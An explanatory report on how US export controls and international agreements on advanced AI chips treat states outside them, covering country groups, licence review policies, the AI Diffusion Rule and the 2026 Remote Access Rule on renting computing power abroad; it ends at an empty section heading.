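# How export controls and agreements on advanced AI treat states outside them

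## What it means for a state to be outside an AI regime

Governments set rules for advanced AI beyond their borders mainly by making agreements with one another and by controlling what companies may sell abroad. Both leave some states outside, but in different ways and with different consequences.

Each member of an agreement chose to join it. A treaty binds its parties, the states that have completed the steps for joining. A signatory has signed the text, usually as a first step, and may not yet be bound by it. A state that stays out is a non-party, and the treaty generally gives it no obligations. A declaration creates no legal duties, though each government still decides whether to endorse it. One example is the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union issued at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023.

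An export control is one government's rule about goods, software and technology that it claims under its own law, so no other country has to join it. The most important such rules for AI are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers. The EAR contain lists of foreign countries called Country Groups. Groups A:1 and A:5 hold close partners of the United States, D:1 and D:4 hold countries of concern, and D:5 holds countries under a US arms embargo. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, explains that the State Department names the embargoed countries in notices in the Federal Register, the US government's gazette. The firm counts 22 countries whose companies the newest US chip rule restricts, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and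 Cuba. The United States did not ask these countries for their consent, and its procedure has no step for doing so.

BIS can also change its rules quickly, because a 2018 statute frees it from the usual duty to propose a rule and take comments first. Its 15 January 2026 change to the policy on chip sales to China took effect the same day. The newest rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (the Remote Access Rule), took effect on publication on 19 November 2026, with comments open until January 2027. It added a licence requirement for five countries, including Singapore and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary may add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Foreign ministries can lobby against these decisions but have no vote on them.

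A state can be "outside" in two senses. A non-party has not accepted an agreement. A non-aligned state is one that an exporting government has left out of its favoured group (the term here is unrelated to the Cold War movement). A state can belong to one category without belonging to the other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) lists Singapore and the United States among the states that formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a voluntary group of government bodies that test AI models. Two years later BIS put Singapore on its licence list, citing the risk of diversion, in which chips sold there reach buyers whom the rules exclude. The United Arab Emirates does not appear in the paper's list of founders, yet US officials start from a presumption that they will approve its chip purchases.

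Signing an AI agreement alongside the United States has so far not settled where a state stands in US chip rules. Israel signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024, on the same day as the United States. But Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the Remote Access Rule, because BIS reserves that status for designers from groups A:1 and A:5 and from Taiwan. Unless BIS has separately approved an Israeli designer, the factory that makes the designer's most advanced chips now needs a licence to ship them anywhere.

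### Why the controls fall on chips

Anyone who obtains the files that make up a trained AI model can copy them, but the chips that train and run the model are physical objects that are expensive and slow to make. Belfield argues that this makes chips a good place to apply rules, because training the largest models takes huge, visible installations and a regular supply of the newest chips, which few companies can provide. By his figures, GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-2. The US government also tried to control the files through its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which covered the weights of some models (the numbers a model learns in training). BIS never enforced that rule and removed it in November 2026.

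Belfield compares the AI chip supply chain with the one for nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinate their nuclear exports, controls a list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. The count is from 2024 and covers firms rather than market shares, but the main firms are still mostly the same.

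Five places matter most:

- United States: Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips on the world market, and American firms also make much of the equipment in chip factories.
- Taiwan: TSMC manufactures most of the leading American designs.
- South Korea: SK Hynix and Samsung, together with the American firm Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data.
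- Netherlands: ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip.
- Japan: Tokyo Electron and other firms supply factory equipment, and Japanese chemical companies make much of the light-sensitive coating that the printing step needs.

Each of the five governments that control one of these steps can hold up the whole chain. The United States avoids part of this dependence by claiming control over many chips made abroad with American technology, under its foreign direct product rule. For the rest, it needs its partners to impose their own controls.

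The leverage has limits. Huawei and other Chinese companies design AI chips that Chinese factories make without ASML's newest machines. Belfield makes his case conditional on progress continuing to depend on ever larger amounts of computing. He thinks chip-based schemes would be much less worthwhile if that stopped being true, or if better algorithms or training spread over many small sites let developers manage with less concentrated hardware. Customers can also use a chip without possessing it, by renting time on it over the internet. US officials call this remote access, and it has changed what a licence has to cover.

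### How an export licence works

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. For the most capable data-centre chips, about 45 countries are on the licence list, up from about 40 before November, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The exporter also needs a licence, wherever the buyer operates, if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, so the rule covers sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Europe.

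The exporter then applies to BIS. BIS estimates that the form takes 29.7 minutes, but the supporting evidence can be extensive. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule from BIS, covers sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower power. The exporter must certify, with data, that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take away factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers. The exporter must also list remote users with ties to any of eight places, including Russia, Iran and China.

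BIS and other agencies review the application, starting from the licence review policy. Under a presumption of approval, officials expect to grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse unless the applicant shows why its case is an exception. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the facts of each application with no default outcome. Legal 500 takes this to mean that BIS is open to granting licences.

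The default affects exports before officials decide on any application. When BIS moved H200-class chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it forecast 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect refusal. A count of refused licences would understate how much a presumption of denial keeps out of a country, because some exporters never apply.

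Suppose a server maker in Texas has an order for 200 servers, each with eight H200 chips, from a locally owned company that will use the machines for its own business. A&O Shearman and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) set out the policies in force since November. Which of them applies depends on the buyer's address:

| Buyer's country | Does the destination require a licence? | Review policy |
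|---|---|---|
| Germany | No | None |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless BIS has preapproved the buyer and every end user | Presumption of approval |
| Thailand | Yes | Case by case |
| China | Yes | Case by case with the January certifications, otherwise presumption of denial |
| Russia | Yes | Presumption of denial |

A shipment's treatment depends on where it starts as well as where it is going. The January rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. Sending the same servers from Singapore to Shanghai would be a re-export, meaning a shipment from one foreign country to another, and BIS would review the license application with a presumption of denial.

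Under BIS's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses*, an export licence covers only the items, end use and parties described in the exporter's application. The exporter must tell the buyer which licence conditions apply to them. BIS relies on what the exporter told it when granting the licence, and can later suspend or revoke the licence under procedures in *Part 750* of the EAR.

Suppose BIS approves the Thai sale and the buyer wants to resell the servers in 2029. Selling them to an Indonesian company is a re-export and needs a new licence. Selling them to another Thai company also needs one, since the requirement covers transfers within the country. If the buyer keeps the servers but starts renting out computing power to Chinese companies above a set volume, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its permission, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced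 AI Chips* (2026). It makes no difference whether the current holder took part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so a company that bought a server second-hand may have to apply to BIS even if it has never dealt with the US government.

BIS (2026) said the new rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round the limits on shipments by renting from data centres in third countries. (Its announcement refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips"; US government documents now use that term in place of AI.) WilmerHale finds it unclear whether Congress has given BIS the authority for every part of the rule.

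### Five ways to treat an outside state

A government, or a group of treaty members, can do one of five things with a state outside its circle:

1. Treat it the same as members. American exporters need no destination licence for most of the world's countries, many of which are in no favoured group.
2. Exempt it, or some buyers in it, from a rule that would otherwise apply. The licence requirement for the D groups leaves out countries that are also in group A:5 or A:6, and preapproved companies in the United Arab Emirates can receive chips without a licence.
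3. Admit it on conditions. Belfield proposes a treaty under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI.
4. Deny it supply. This is the default for Russia and the other embargoed countries, and for China where the most powerful chips are concerned.
5. Penalise it for helping others to evade the rules. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the Commerce Department will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider restricting imports from them.

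Penalties can also fall on companies and individuals. Foreigners who take part in evasion risk being added to the Entity List, a US blacklist of people and organisations. Exporters need a special licence to supply anyone on the list with controlled goods.

Governments can do more about some conditions than others. For the five countries that joined the licence list in November, officials look at how well the country's own export controls work and how far it cooperates with BIS on enforcement, the National Law Review reports. Thailand can act on both. The Chinese government can do much less about the January conditions for China. Several protect American customers' place in the queue, and others concern the conduct of the exporter and the individual buyer, so China could not meet them by adopting a policy or signing an agreement.

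One country can receive several of these treatments at once, because the rules depend on the buyer as well as the country. In Malaysia, an American cloud company can receive advanced chips without a licence as long as its supplier files monthly reports. A Malaysian company has to wait while its supplier applies for a licence and officials review the application. For a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia, there is a presumption that a licence for the most powerful chips will be denied. If the Malaysian government tolerated evasion by any of these companies, Malaysian exporters of unrelated goods could face new barriers in the American market.

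## How US chip rules sort destination countries

Malaysian companies have needed a US licence to buy advanced AI chips only since November 2026. Before then, American exporters could in practice ship freely to any Malaysian company without a parent company in China or another embargoed country. BIS changed this because it decided that chips sold in Malaysia were too likely to reach buyers the rules are meant to exclude. In this section, an outside state is a country that US chip rules leave out of their favoured group. BIS has defined that group in four different ways since October 2022, and its reasons have changed too.

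### From China to about 40 countries

BIS released its first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The controls required exporters to get a licence to send China the most capable chips and some of the machines that make them. BIS wanted to keep foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI. It expected them to use AI for faster military planning, autonomous military systems and tracking citizens, according to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

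In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement for chips to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) counts 43 countries in the three groups and attributes the extension to transshipment, the routing of goods through a third country, which could let a Chinese buyer order chips through a company elsewhere. The same rule introduced a headquarters test, based on where buyers and their parent companies are headquartered.

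BIS sorted countries for the AI chip rules using groups that it already kept for other purposes. Two of these are D:1, which lists countries that raise general national security concerns, and D:4, which lists countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The groups brought most of the Middle East under the chip rules, along with former Soviet republics such as Kazakhstan. Malaysia and Singapore were in none of them, so exporters could keep shipping there without a licence, although both are large trading hubs.

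The change was mild on paper for many of the added countries. A&O Shearman reports that officials review licence applications for D:1 and D:4 countries with a presumption of approval, so the requirement mainly delays the exporter.

### Three tiers and a quota

By January 2025 BIS had seen credible reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was required. BIS argued that even a sale to a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls carried some risk of theft or diversion. It also thought that the rest of the world could benefit from AI only if foreign companies had large numbers of chips, and that American developers might have to build large data centres abroad.

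The AI Diffusion Rule was an attempt to allow for all of this at once. BIS required a licence for the most capable chips everywhere in the world, and then relaxed the requirement by different amounts in three tiers of countries:

- Tier 1 held the United States and 18 partners. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulation, lists them as Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Exporters could use an exception to ship there without applying for a licence.
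- Tier 2 held most of the world. Officials would presume approval until a country had received a fixed quantity of chips, and would then refuse further applications, as BIS announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025).
- Tier 3 held Macau and the embargoed countries of group D:5. Officials would presume denial for any quantity.

Tier 2 included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and 17 of the 27 EU member states, among them Poland and Portugal. The other ten member states were in Tier 1. A German company sending its own servers to a customer in Warsaw would have been re-exporting them to a country with a quota.

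The quotas are set in total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or roughly 16,000 TPP per chip. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the Tier 2 allocation as 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. That is about 49,000 H100s, close to the cap of 50,000 in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* (2025).

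A government could double its country's quota by signing an arrangement with the United States. TecEx's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a guide for companies that ship technology, explains that the government had to align its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. The regulation separately lists countries that have given such assurances and so qualify for a higher allocation.

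Small orders were outside the quota. *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, a section of the EAR, allowed a customer to receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year without a licence. The customer had to certify that it was within the limit, and no company with a parent in Macau or an embargoed country could use the exception.

The tiers also applied to AI models. BIS controlled the weights of closed models whose training had taken at least 10^26 computational operations, unless an openly available model was already more powerful. Companies from Tier 1 countries could hold these weights in most of the world without a licence. Companies based elsewhere needed a licence, which officials would presumptively deny, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A Tier 2 government could get its companies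 a larger chip quota by signing an agreement with the United States, but there was no equivalent quota for weights.

### What a government would have gained by signing

If a Tier 2 government adopted US-style controls, its country's quota would double, allowing buyers there roughly another 50,000 chips by the end of 2027. Whether this was worthwhile depended mostly on whether the country was likely to use up its first 50,000.

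ArentFox Schiff complained that every Tier 2 country had the same allocation, "be it India or the Solomon Islands", and expected a compliance nightmare. The uniform quota also weakened the incentive created by the offer to double it. The Solomon Islands would never have filled its original quota, so doubling it would have made no difference there. For India, even the doubled quota was small. A single American cluster, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, already had about 100,000 chips of this class at the end of 2024. The offer would have mattered most to countries between these extremes that planned a few large data centres and had their own companies to run them.

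Even these countries had other ways to get chips. Exempt orders did not count against the quota, so thirty unrelated customers buying the maximum could have brought in about 50,000 chips every year. (A conglomerate could not multiply its share by ordering through subsidiaries, because BIS added up everything that went to the same ultimate parent.)

A cloud company from a Tier 1 country could apply for one authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries, and BIS would not count the chips in them against the host country's quota. The company had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its controlled chips in the United States. A company with a million controlled chips could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, well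 above Malaysia's entire basic quota.

Companies from Tier 2 countries could apply for a narrower authorisation covering specified locations. BIS explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that each authorised company would have its own allocation, and its chips would stop counting against the host country's. In return, the company had to meet US requirements on cybersecurity, ownership, staff and supply chains.

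A government that refused to sign could therefore still have had plenty of advanced chips on its territory. Only chips owned by domestic companies without an authorisation would have been scarce, and those companies could have tried to satisfy BIS without their government's help. The incentive to sign was strongest for governments that wanted AI computing to be nationally owned and had little use for it in an American company's data centre.

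The reward was also short-lived, because BIS set quotas only up to 2027. It declined to name figures for later years, saying that security needs and the industry were still changing. A government would have had to make slow, hard-to-reverse changes to its laws and customs enforcement in return for three years of larger purchases. BIS counted exports towards the quotas from 1 January 2025, two weeks before it published the rule.

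Nobody knows how many governments would have accepted. The list of countries that had given assurances was still empty in July 2025, but by then being on it brought no benefit, because BIS had announced in May, a few days before exporters had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule.

### The objections, and eighteen months in between

On the day of the announcement, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said in a joint statement that they were concerned about limits on chips for selected EU members. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and no threat to its security. They objected as much to how the rule ranked countries as to the number of chips it allowed. The rule gave Poland, a NATO ally that hosts American troops, the same quota as countries with no security ties to the United States.

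Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from industry and from US partners and allies. BIS said it dropped the rule because it stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). The new administration had reasons to criticize its predecessor's policy strongly. Exporters never had to comply with the rule, so the administration had little time to observe its effects, and the harm to relations came from publishing the ranking of countries.

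Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule while its formal rescission was pending. But the rule's text stayed in the EAR, and it had incorporated older rules. In the February 2025 version of *Regional stability*, the section of the EAR that contains the chip requirements, the most capable chips appear under the worldwide requirement, and only less capable ones still have a separate requirement for the D groups. Since BIS was no longer enforcing the worldwide requirement, an exporter who read this after May 2025 could reasonably wonder whether sending top-end chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still required a licence.

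Lawyers could get the rules' status wrong too. Crowell & Moring told clients in May 2025 that BIS had formally rescinded the rule, but BIS did not do so for another eighteen months. BIS did not settle the question about subsidiaries until 31 May 2026, when its guidance said that the 2023 headquarters requirement had always been in force. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) warns that companies may have accidentally broken the law in the meantime.

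The Commerce Department meanwhile worked on a replacement for the Diffusion Rule, which had called for changes in governments' policies but not for investment. A draft from early 2026 would have made large purchases depend on assurances from the buyer's government and on investment in the United States. The investment condition would have favoured rich states, such as those in the Gulf, over states with good export controls but little capital to invest abroad. The department withdrew the draft in March 2026, before it took effect.

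### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

In November 2026, BIS adopted the Remote Access Rule, published as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule removes the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement and returns to the D groups, with no worldwide tiers or quotas. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by name, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal.

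Most of the old Tier 2 gained from this. Poland, Portugal, India and Switzerland had quotas under the Diffusion Rule and now face no licence requirement based on destination. The five named countries are worse off in one respect than they would have been under that rule, because BIS also abolished the exemption for small orders. A Malaysian university now generally needs a licence to buy one server with eight H200s, whereas under the Diffusion Rule it could have bought two hundred such servers in a year without a licence.

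BIS has some evidence for its view of Southeast Asia. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies over the last two years had passed through the region. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) also describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, funnelled Nvidia chips to China, though the company says its business was lawful. Singapore's government replied that it does not condone companies using the country to get round other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). This evidence does not explain why Brazil is on the list. Reported cases are also an imperfect guide to where diversion happens, since journalists and investigators find more of it where they look hardest.

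#### What officials weigh

Officials review sales to the five countries case by case, weighing each sale's effect on US national security and foreign policy, the destination country's export controls, and its government's cooperation with BIS. Approval therefore depends partly on things the buyer does not control. A Malaysian bank with spotless records could have trouble buying servers because Malaysian customs officers miss too many re-exports. This gives the bank a reason to press its government for better enforcement.

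Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Disclosure would make it easier to notice missing chips, but BIS has not said how much weight it would give to such a step, or what standard of enforcement it would accept. A Tier 2 government under the Diffusion Rule could see in advance what it would gain by signing an agreement, whereas the governments of the five countries have to improve their controls first and then learn from licence decisions whether it made a difference.

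The order of the review policies is also odd. Countries in groups D:1 and D:4 that are not under embargo keep their presumption of approval, although these groups are supposed to list countries of concern. Singapore, which was in none of these groups, gets case-by-case review. On paper, an exporter has a better chance of approval for a sale to Kazakhstan than to Singapore. This makes some sense if BIS is worried mainly about the volume of trade passing through a country, but much less if the groups are meant to rank countries by how much the United States trusts them.

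#### The exclusion for American companies

American-owned companies are exempt from the licence requirement in all five countries, but the exporter must file a monthly report by the first business day of the next month. According to National Law Review, the report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product, its classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS can use these reports to build a record of what American companies have installed in each country, but it does not approve the shipments beforehand.

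A reasonable argument for the exclusion is that the US government can inspect, fine and prosecute an American parent company much more easily than a foreign one. But the exclusion gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local competitors, who must wait for a decision. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the exclusion sets no limit on the share of its chips that an American company may keep in one of these countries.

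Hendrichs thinks the burden will fall on those who want to own their chips, including telephone companies, research institutes and government-backed AI projects. He expects less change for companies that rent capacity from an American cloud provider. A delay can be enough to stop a purchase, because lenders will not finance a data centre if the owner cannot tell them when the chips will arrive. He says some deals in Malaysia were on hold even before the rule came out.

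#### How the list can grow

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the Commerce Secretary's power to add countries to the list but mentions no numerical test for what BIS calls an unacceptable risk of diversion. BIS's summary of the rule explains how the Secretary adds a country but gives no procedure for removing one, so a listed government has no fixed date or milestone to work towards.

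Governments may also get little warning. BIS released the rule on 16 November and put it into effect on the 19th, with 30 days for shipments already on their way. BIS had given exporters 120 days to prepare for most of the Diffusion Rule. But a long notice period lets buyers in the affected countries stock up before the deadline.

A country's classification also affects companies that design chips. A factory making an advanced logic chip for a customer must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre product unless it can show otherwise. BIS has removed two ways of overcoming that presumption for designers located in the D groups or the five countries, or with a parent company there. According to National Law Review, these designers must now generally have "approved" or "authorized" status. A chip designer in Singapore therefore faces extra checks when ordering from a factory in Taiwan,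 even if it has never bought an AI chip.

### One order, four buyers

The table shows how each of the last three rules treats an order for 5,000 H200s, about 80 million TPP, when the buyer is a German company in Germany, a Malaysian company in Malaysia, an American cloud company in Malaysia, or a Chinese company in China. The first three buyers have no Chinese customers.

| Buyer | October 2023 rule | AI Diffusion Rule, as written | Remote Access Rule |
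|---|---|---|---|
| German company | No licence | No licence, under the Tier 1 exception | No licence |
| Malaysian company | No licence | Licence, with presumption of approval until the quota runs out | Licence, case by case |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | No licence | No separate licence with a worldwide authorisation | No licence, but monthly reports |
| Chinese company | Licence, with presumption of denial | Licence, with presumption of denial | Licence, case by case under the January 2026 conditions |

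The Malaysian company's order would have taken up about a tenth of Malaysia's quota under the Diffusion Rule. A buyer willing to spread the order over three calendar years could have avoided the quota by taking 1,700 chips a year, or 5,100 in total. Neither option exists now, and although the company no longer faces a quota, it can't count on receiving any particular number of chips.

An American company would have needed more than 71,000 controlled chips worldwide to keep 5,000 of them in Malaysia under the 7% limit. Microsoft or Amazon could easily have met that requirement, but a small American cloud company could not have and would have had to use another route. Today large and small companies can ship the chips on the same terms.

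The Chinese company's position has improved since 2023, but only for H200s and less powerful chips shipped directly from the United States. Under the 50% cap on shipments to China and Macau, the order could go ahead only after American customers had taken at least 10,000 H200s. Other Chinese buyers' orders count toward the same cap. The other three buyers could order a more powerful chip on the same terms.

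Every version of the rules has protected the German buyer because Germany is among the favoured countries, but that protection now depends on who the buyer's customers are. If it rents out more than 12 million TPP, about 15% of the order, to Chinese companies, it needs a BIS licence, as a data centre in Malaysia would.

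## Rules that follow chips into third countries

Some of BIS's rules depend on who uses a chip, wherever the chip is, because Chinese companies can get around country lists by buying chips through foreign subsidiaries or renting them. In this section, the outside states are the embargoed countries of group D:5, and a third country is any other country, including close American allies, except the United States itself.

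### The headquarters rule

Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world for an entity headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The Bureau of Industry and Security added this test in its October 2023 rule. By then it had seen Chinese companies use third countries to divert or access restricted items, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

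The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership. Suppose a group in Shenzhen owns a Luxembourg holding company, which owns an Irish company, which orders servers for a site in Dublin. The exporter needs a licence even though the servers will never go to China. A French-owned company in the same city can buy the same servers without one. The Irish government cannot change either result, because the test depends only on who owns the buyer.

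The rule was less clear about renting. If a Chinese company rents chips from a Malaysian data centre, the data centre owns them, but it may have bought them to serve that one customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 text did not expressly cover this arrangement, so Chinese companies appeared free to rent time on chips they could not lawfully buy. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, would have needed a licence to receive advanced chips itself. It prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*.

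### What section 744.24 requires

The Remote Access Rule adds a new section, § 744.24, to the EAR to cover renting. Anyone who ships advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from Macau or the D:5 countries. No licence exceptions apply, and officials review applications case by case. On paper, this makes renting easier than owning, since officials apply a presumption of denial when a Chinese-owned company wants the most powerful chips for itself.

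The rule applies to data centres in any foreign country, and WilmerHale notes that it makes no exception for those run by American companies. An American cloud company can ship chips to Malaysia without a destination licence, but it still has to count its Chinese customers there. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, National Law Review points out, because nobody has exported the chips in them. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering § 744.24, while a data centre in Japan would need a licence to offer the same service. The US government can monitor an operator in Virginia more easily, but the licence requirement still gives data centres in the United States an advantage over those in allied countries.

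BIS adds up the access that all covered companies have at a data centre, so ten Chinese customers with 80 H100s each would together exceed the limit. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings, because BIS also adds up access across "linked data centres", meaning separate sites that are connected physically or digitally and share resources and workloads as one.

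Unrelated data centres each have their own limit. But a customer could rent 700 chips in each of three such centres and connect them for a single training run. The sites might then count as linked, even though none of the operators knew about the others.

According to Holland & Knight, BIS also intends the rule to cover indirect access, where a data centre's customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a D:5 company or provides models to one. For example, a Dutch start-up that rents chips in Norway and supplies its model to a Chinese retailer could bring the Norwegian data centre under the rule if the start-up used enough computing power.

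#### The limit in hardware

A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it uses. For an H100 using 16-bit numbers, this is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. A group of 757 H100s has an aggregate TPP of 11,984,824, just under the limit, and adding one more chip puts the group over it, at 12,000,656.

BIS did not translate the limit into hardware, so National Law Review made its own estimates:

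| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, and customers reach it with fewer machines as each new generation of chips comes out.

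The limit is also low compared with what training a leading model takes. If 757 H100s ran at 40% of their peak speed, a fairly typical rate for training, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second and need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. If suppliers and operators observe the limit, a rented cluster should therefore be far too small for the largest training runs.

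Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one, and a single server with eight H100s is enough for many capable models. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule targets computing power that companies could use for either purpose, but the rule will do little to restrict running models on computing power below the limit.

#### What a supplier has to find out

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and under the EAR "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier that wants to show it did not know about Chinese customers has to get information about the data centre's own customer checks that it can give to BIS. These checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS wants to catch companies that restructure or spin off a unit to escape the rule.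 Holland & Knight thinks the wording stretches the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership. A Singapore start-up with a minority Chinese shareholder who can veto its decisions would be a difficult case.

If a data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must presume that it is over the limit, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping. Earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security already treated it as a warning sign if a cloud company could not affirm that its users had no headquarters in China. Under the new rule, silence explicitly gives the supplier presumptive "knowledge", which makes it much riskier to ship without resolving the doubt. But a cloud company can have ordinary reasons for keeping its customer list from Nvidia, which has invested in several of its competitors.

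*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia has started to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. This should help against smuggling, but it doesn't help much with enforcing § 744.24, because a chip can stay in the right building while a customer in Shanghai uses it remotely.

Two further provisions make the requirement harder to avoid. US rules often disregard American parts that make up only a small share of a foreign product's value, but this doesn't apply to a foreign-made server containing controlled chips if the company knows of the restricted use. BIS can also tell individual companies by letter that they need a licence for particular items, whatever they knew beforehand.

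### When the customers change

Suppose a Spanish company installs 2,000 H100s in 2027 for European customers. Its supplier needs no licence but must tell the company that a later change to a restricted use would require BIS's permission, according to National Law Review. In 2028 the company rents 700 of the chips, totalling 11.1 million TPP, to a Chinese game developer, which is within the limit. A second Chinese customer then asks for 60 chips. This would raise the total to 12.03 million TPP, above the limit, so the company needs a licence before it can accept the order. BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Spain, even though the chips have not moved.

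The company could also cross the limit without taking on new customers. If a Chinese group bought one of its existing European customers, that customer's chips would start to count toward the limit. An operator therefore has to keep checking who owns its customers for as long as it has the chips.

Data centres that were already over the limit when the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue the service. Otherwise, BIS says, they will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that this licence would lift. Many of these operators probably broke no rule, as they understood it, when they signed their contracts, so BIS is threatening their future supply of chips. That is still a serious threat to any company that plans to stay in the business, because it will need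 newer chips within a few years. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January, which leaves it only four weeks to correct any mistakes before the deadline.

#### The exception for recommender systems

A data centre does not need a § 744.24 licence for computing power provided exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", as long as someone relying on the exception reports the arrangement to BIS. Companies use these systems only to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, based on things like a user's past behaviour. Online shops and social media companies depend on them, and BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. A Chinese video app could use the exception to rent thousands of chips in Finland to choose which clip to show next, but not if the same chips also ran its chatbot.

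The exception will be hard to check because the same hardware can do both jobs, and a cloud company often cannot see what its customers are computing. BIS will have the report, but it would need technical evidence or an informant to verify it.

### How the rule puts pressure on governments

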